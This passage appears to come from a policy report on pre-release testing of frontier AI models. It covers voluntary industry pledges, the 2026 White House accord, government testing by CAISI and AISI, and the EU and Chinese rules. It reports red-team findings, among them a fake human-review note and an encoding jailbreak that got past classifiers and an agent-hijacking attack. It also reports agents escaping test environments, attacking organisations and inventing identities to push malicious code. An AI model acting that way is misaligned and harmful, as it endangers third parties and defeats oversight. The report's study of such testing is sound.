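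All three cases became public because employees talked, emails leaked or outsiders noticed a missing document. No procedure for checking the promises uncovered any of them. These three could therefore be most of the rushed tests or only a small fraction of them.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also limited releases at some cost to themselves. In the clearest example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026. It gave up potential sales to everyone else while rivals were selling their best models freely.

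Anthropic went further than its own safety policy required. It also had an interest in being careful, since an attack carried out with its model would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought lawsuits. The case therefore does not show what the company would do if a written promise conflicted with its interests. The restriction also did not cover Anthropic's own staff, who were already using an early version.

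Even after this episode, the White House was reportedly considering an executive order by early May under which a working group could oversee tests before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). His organisation has long wanted binding rules, so the remark is better evidence of its position than of the government's reasoning.

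In a second example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". The halt came two months after the Hugging Face attack and one day before a White House meeting on AI safety, so it is difficult to say how much test results, rather than politics, influenced the decision.

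### The accord of September 2026

That meeting produced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Musk, whose xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly proposed the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

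The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists the four steps in the one-page document. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that makes sure the controls work. It should hire an external auditor to assess the controls independently. An independent committee of its board should receive the reports.

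None of these steps requires a model to pass a test before release. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Knight Capital's reviews checked much the same thing and missed how its trading system might go wrong. An auditor who reads the accord narrowly could likewise miss how a frontier model might go wrong.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, each company would need to see what its rivals do internally, and the accord doesn't arrange for this. NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before.

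The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the signers met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to several. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

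These dates make the promise easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on January 1 or does not. They are much less useful for judging the audit itself. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Four weeks is enough to sign a contract, but when METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic, attacking part of one monitoring system took three weeks.

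Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. The testing inequality suggests why it matters who receives the auditor's findings. In the earlier example, outsiders had a one-in-twenty chance of noticing a missed test, so a developer that cared only about its reputation would test only if it feared a loss of more than 100 million. If an auditor raised that chance to one in two, a feared loss of 10 million would be enough. But the chance rises only if outsiders learn the findings, and under the accord the findings go to the company's board.

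### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a broader declaration on November 9. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which probably explains the additions but not Sakana AI's absence.

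*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, though the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement.

The central sentence on testing in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders no access to its model could say that its existing practice was appropriate. Developers only "recognize the importance" of rigorous internal red-teaming.

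Other parts are more ambitious. Signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make missing tests much easier to notice. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment has no effect yet in countries without such standards. The signers gave no date for the repository or the common evaluation framework they plan to build.

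The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on how urgent verification is. The Élysée's version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification", but the Canadian version leaves verification off this list.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four promises, and they were also the only two companies with full marks for red-teaming in 2024. Joint promises seem to attract the companies that already disclose the most about their tests, while a developer that tests little can decline to sign without penalty. Companies are still making new pledges. On December 4, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for "responsible development" that came out of a meeting with King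 Charles III.

### Responsible Care and the surveillance effect

AI companies have been promising to test for little more than three years, but the chemical industry has a much longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. For its first decade, the code had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties.

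*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the emissions that US plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

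Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that it cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A promise may work well when keeping it is already in the company's interest, and badly when outsiders get most of the benefit.

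AI models can have both kinds of fault. Developers lose business if a model deletes a customer's files, so they have a reason to find such faults, and a shared code of good testing could help. But if a model helps someone attack a hospital, the harm falls mostly on other people, as it does with pollution.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record seldom improved.

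Promises made freely under regular surveillance did best, and the lenders in Black and colleagues' study were in a similar position. The signers of the September accord, by contrast, faced public anger over recent hacking incidents and no routine inspection. The comparison is limited because air regulators had decades of practice and could measure chimney emissions.

### Quick to make, easy to rewrite

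The strongest argument for promises is speed. The September accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week, and companies drafted tests for biological and cyber risks before any legislature had defined them. Companies can also replace a test as soon as it no longer suits newer models, whereas regulators would have to amend a rule. Legislators can also use promises as a first draft of law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

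Voluntary commitments can also delay legislation. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that his government would not limit AI development, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president opposes. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress was still at an impasse.

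Critics say that companies keep such promises only when doing so does little harm to their business, and the evidence partly supports them. All the scored companies complied where compliance also served as marketing, but few did where it meant publishing safety results. The frameworks that companies rewrote also became looser as competition grew. Mythos Preview is an exception, because holding that model back was expensive. It may be fairer to say that companies sometimes make expensive decisions when their own tests alarm them, but that a written promise has rarely been the reason.

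A promise can also have legal force that the company did not intend. A company that advertises tests it did not run could face a claim under the business-practices law that California is using against OpenAI. Lawyers may try to reduce that risk by adding more phrases like "where appropriate" to the next promise. Wang and colleagues instead recommend exact wording, different duties for different kinds of company, and a public report on what each company did, published about six months after signing. For the September accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

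## What do voluntary government tests of new models achieve?

A company that tests its own model against its own promise leaves outsiders to take its word for the result. Since 2024 two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, have tested new models themselves. Neither can block a release, so they depend on developers to let them in and to repair what they find. (Other parts of a government may be less restrained, as Anthropic discovered when export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.)

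### How officials test a model they cannot block

First the developer signs an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

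The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. A version without safeguards lets them measure that knowledge, and they can test the version with safeguards to see how hard the knowledge is to extract.

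Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the weakest and refine it against stronger ones. Anthropic also showed them the live scores of its screening classifiers, so they could see how close each attempt had come to getting through.

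CAISI focuses on national security, including hacking and chemical and biological weapons. A taskforce called TRAINS supplies specialists from other parts of government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This work does not target the faults that bank examiners look for, such as a model that rejects too many creditworthy applicants.

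Testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Most of these reports stay private, though AISI published its results for Mythos Preview.

### From two agreements to an unpublished framework

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. The new agreements allow tests in classified environments.

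That left one large American developer, Meta, without a testing agreement. In June Quartz (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that officials were pressing Meta to sign, and Meta said it expected to. Meta attended the White House briefing on the government's testing framework in August and signed the September accord, but neither is an agreement to let CAISI test its models. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed one.

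Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, created a second way for developers to submit models for government testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, has only a consulting role.

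The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the government cannot use the order to require approval before release.

It gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they met the deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials must store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials, rather than one agency, take part in each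 review.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the White House did not let companies scan or photograph the framework's final text, so even those invited to read it were relying largely on memory. CBS News reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished, and it appears not to have been released since.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the June order | UK AISI |
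|---|---|---|---|
| When testers get access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | During development and after release, if the developer agrees |
| Which models | Those of companies that have signed | Closed models that the NSA's director designates | Those that developers provide |
| Main concern | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, other security risks | Hacking | Hacking and biological misuse, among others |
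| What the public sees | Some reports until June 2026, then none | Neither the benchmark nor the rules | Some results |

### What the tests have found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models, but the total seems to include evaluations done after release too. CAISI did not say how many evaluations found a fault or led to a change in a product.

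Two published cases help show what these tests achieve. The first is a test of OpenAI's safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI began trying to break these safeguards in May 2025, two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent and three before GPT-5. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden question. OpenAI gave them access to prototypes of the safeguards and to the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

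AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration faults that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI repaired the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers, and then AISI attacked again. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been caught and banned before finishing one.

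In the second case, Anthropic let CAISI and AISI test several early versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it deployed those models. The testers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the text could get a request past the classifier, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic decided that a patch was not enough to fix this and restructured the whole system of safeguards.

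Neither company gives a date for each repair. Anthropic says only that testers found faults before and after deployment, and OpenAI's exchanges with AISI continued through both launches. But the testers worked on prototypes, which the developers changed in response, so at least some repairs almost certainly came before release.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. But it found two serious flaws only when it attacked the released product, so testing that ended at launch would have missed them. CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and about half its attempts succeeded. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.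 OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The evidence for all three cases comes from the developers. NIST credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details, as does the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to OpenAI, AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger by the end. But companies choose which cases to publicize, and they have little reason to describe a fault they decided not to fix.

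It is also hard to say what would have happened without the government testers. OpenAI ran other campaigns against the same safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, which might have found some of the same faults. Other testers were probably more likely to miss the hijacking attack than the other faults, because it required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI. In these accounts, every repair strengthened a safeguard, but no developer delayed or cancelled a release because of what a government found. Voluntary testers have the least influence over that decision.

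### Why companies let the government in

Voluntary tests give developers skilled help from government. Anthropic says that governments bring deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers think, including some expertise that no private firm could hire. Microsoft said it joined to build trust and improve the science of testing, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

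Developers also want the government to think well of them. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the June order has no penalty for staying out, but that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks federal contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

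Recent events have shown that losing the government's favor can harm a developer. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The export controls followed in June. Neither measure punished a developer for refusing a test, but developers that remember them may not see an invitation from Washington as entirely optional.

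This pressure could work better than a public pledge, because officials know at once when a company declines to hand over a model. But a developer can earn goodwill by giving officials access to its model, even if it doesn't fix the faults that testing finds.

Some companies probably also hope to head off stricter or more scattered laws. OpenAI has called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, within a single national safety regime. It argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. That objection would also apply to New York's testing centre, a state body similar to CAISI. But Levi and colleagues think the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight, so taking part could help bring about the stricter laws that these companies hope to avoid.

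Taking part has drawbacks for developers. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models and what their own testers have found. It also warns that federal systems holding these details could become targets for attackers.

### Secret tests under secret rules

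CAISI used to publish some of its work, including research on security weaknesses in Chinese models. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reports on June 30, and his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. Five months after the instruction, the centre was still not publishing. The 2024 agreements did not guarantee publication, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so officials could stop it without breaking them.

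Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He worries that officials could use secret rules to demand too much, whereas others fear they will demand too little.

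Smaller developers have a more practical complaint, which is that firms that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

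In a brief official reply, a White House official told Axios that information need not be broadcast to everyone just because it is unclassified. A better argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret is that a developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to do badly on them, or tune its safeguards to those tasks alone. Publishing a set of hacking tests could also help hackers.

That argument applies to the test questions, but not to the rules on who must be asked, how long a review lasts or what happens to a bad result. Bank examinations show that rules can be public while other information stays confidential. A lender's results are confidential, but the examiners' manual is public, so every lender can read in advance what an examiner will ask. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar compromise for the order. Research centres that already have government funding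 and security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would independently assess the classified standards. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources.

### Thirty days

The order's 30-day access period was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared benchmark, but probably not enough to find a subtle flaw, wait for a repair and attack the repaired version. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted about three months, with meetings roughly every week.

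Officials have also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to public release. The results are more relevant because the tested model is nearly the one people will use. However, testers then find any serious fault when the developer has the least time to fix it and the most to lose by delaying the release.

Longer reviews would have drawbacks too, because they would delay defenders who want to use a new model to find holes in their systems. Testing also need not be limited to the 30 days. That period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before its public launch, and CAISI's separate agreements let it test both earlier and later. A short window matters much less if the testers already know the system, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before a launch.

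### When a developer says no

Anthropic had given AISI some of the deepest access any company has described, but in September 2026 it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the *Financial Times*). The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether AISI would get the model later.

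The reason is uncertain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, but so was Mythos 5, which AISI was allowed to test. Across 122 runs of its cyber tests, AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of these. In one case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the person in charge of a genuine open-source project to accept its malicious code. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations, so caution about the tests may be part of the reason, although no one has confirmed this.

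Whatever the motive, the institute lost its chance to test a newer model than one that had just misbehaved in its tests, and it could do nothing about it. Banks, by contrast, cannot refuse an examination after the previous one went badly.

The American framework also excludes open models by design. Anyone can download and run these models, and the framework states that it does not restrict them after release. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The framework also does not cover Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who advises on AI at a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for their leading open models. That is a fair defence of a voluntary scheme for American companies, but it does not identify the right tool.

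### Whom the testers answer to

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

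Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The administration, which had already quarrelled with one developer, could also use findings against that company. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

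Others think the move could help. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, and officials close to the president may find it easier to get more. Coordination is also difficult now that the NSA runs the classified benchmark while CAISI holds the agreements with developers. AISI is part of a government too, so answering to politicians does not by itself make a tester unreliable.

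No one has produced an example of the White House changing one of the centre's findings. But outsiders could not tell if it had, because the centre publishes nothing.

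## Which laws already require testing before release?

CAISI and AISI can test only the models that developers agree to hand over, but some laws give developers less choice. The EU requires companies to test their most capable models, and China also makes providers of public AI services wait for official approval. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish how they assess their models.

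| Law | What the developer must do before release | Who judges the result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test the model and document the tests | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can check | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test the system against measures set in advance | Usually the developer | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
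| China's rules on generative AI | Test the service and obtain clearance | The internet regulator | Since August 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a summary of its risk assessments | The developer, under its own published framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer, with a state office overseeing the law | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | The developer and its auditor | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

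### Europe's duty to evaluate

The AI Act applies its strictest rules on models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are among the most capable models and could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

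Article 55 doesn't specify when the evaluation must happen. The Act's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties. A developer that released a model and tested it a week later would probably be in breach, though it could argue that Article 55 doesn't explicitly require testing before release.

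### What the code of practice adds

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and completed in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signers. Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

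The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large numbers of people or important decision-makers. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has already set, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

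The chapter describes the tests in far more detail than the promises companies made at the White House did. It says testers should try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. Where appropriate, testers should get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. OpenAI reportedly allowed one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks.

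Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they searched early and still could not appoint anyone suitable. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A developer that proceeds without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

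The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the results in a "Model Report". The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more samples and compare the developer's scores with what the model did. The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Google's safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about that long after the model's release. The code still requires the developer to complete the assessment before release.

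The code requires developers to test their models, but they can release a model without the AI Office approving the report. Developers also set the limit that a model must stay under and judge whether it does. German banks with similar freedom over their capital models understated the risks. The code's safety margin, outside evaluators and raw samples should make it harder for AI developers to do the same, but only if someone at the AI Office reads the reports closely.

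The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were worried about staffing and wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and they warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

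The office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through the developer's interface or for the source code. Before any evaluation, it must consult a board of national representatives. It can order an evaluation only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, whereas a bank examiner needs no comparable reason to open a lender's files.

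Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A company with annual sales of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million. In the earlier invented example, a penalty of 100 million made a test worthwhile even when the authority caught only one missed test in twenty. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to influence developers if they believe the Commission would impose something close to it.

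The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner did not say which companies received them. This first round looks more like an examination than an investigation, because it went to leading developers as a group.

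The Commission asked more pointed questions in October, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced an evaluation of its own or a fine under these powers.

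The European Commission is preparing for deeper checks. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, as METR did at Anthropic. Topics include who could grade the evaluators, what access they need and when a company may redact their findings.

### Does the Act cover experiments?

The AI Act may not apply to the tests that went wrong. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face were never on sale in the EU, OpenAI can argue that Article 55 did not apply to them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach.

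The same article, however, requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code of practice also supports this broad reading, since its signers agree to assess models throughout their life, including before release. The reading is stronger if the model later went on sale or was a version of one already on the market.

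If the exclusion is broad, any developer could use a powerful model internally for months before having to complete the tests the EU requires to protect customers.

### High-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place. It requires developers to test these systems before putting them on the market or into service, against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit the system's purpose. They must also examine their training data for possible biases. Developers of European credit models will therefore have a written duty to test, which US lending law has never imposed.

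In most cases, the developer checks its own compliance. A company selling a model that scores loan applicants would review its own documentation and quality controls, declare that the system meets the rules and register it in an EU database. No official or outside body would have to look at the results first. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied official EU standards. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device or lift goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

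None of this applies yet. Legislators postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems, rather than build them, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before deployment and notify the authorities of the results.

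### China's question bank

China requires approval before some generative AI services are released. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Most public chatbots fall into this group.

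The provider tests its own model or hires someone to do so. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes the method, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has kept the same approach since November 2025. Under TC260-003, the provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

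Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses the right questions. One contains questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285 in a sample of 300. The other contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300, so a provider can't pass by building a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

A model can pass this kind of self-run test by luck. One that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time should fail, but it has about a one-in-six chance of giving at least 900 acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000, and a provider that quietly drew a second sample would get another chance. Officials limit this risk by asking their own questions. The provider submits its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model before the national regulator makes the final decision. The service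 cannot lawfully open to the public without clearance.

The *Financial Times* described these official tests in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). An employee of one AI company said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company consulted its peers, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is a single anonymous account, but it shows a test delaying a release and changing the product, and examples of that are hard to find in the record of voluntary testing.

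Seventeen of the 31 risks concern discrimination or prohibited content, including political content such as incitement to subvert the state. The rest include breaches of business secrets, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers. TC260-003 mentions malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that copies itself as dangers that providers should watch, but it sets no questions or pass rates for them. A model able to take over a company's network could still pass the assessment. The measures also exempt models that a developer uses only internally, so the assessment requirement does not cover the kind of experiment that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

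### California, New York and Illinois

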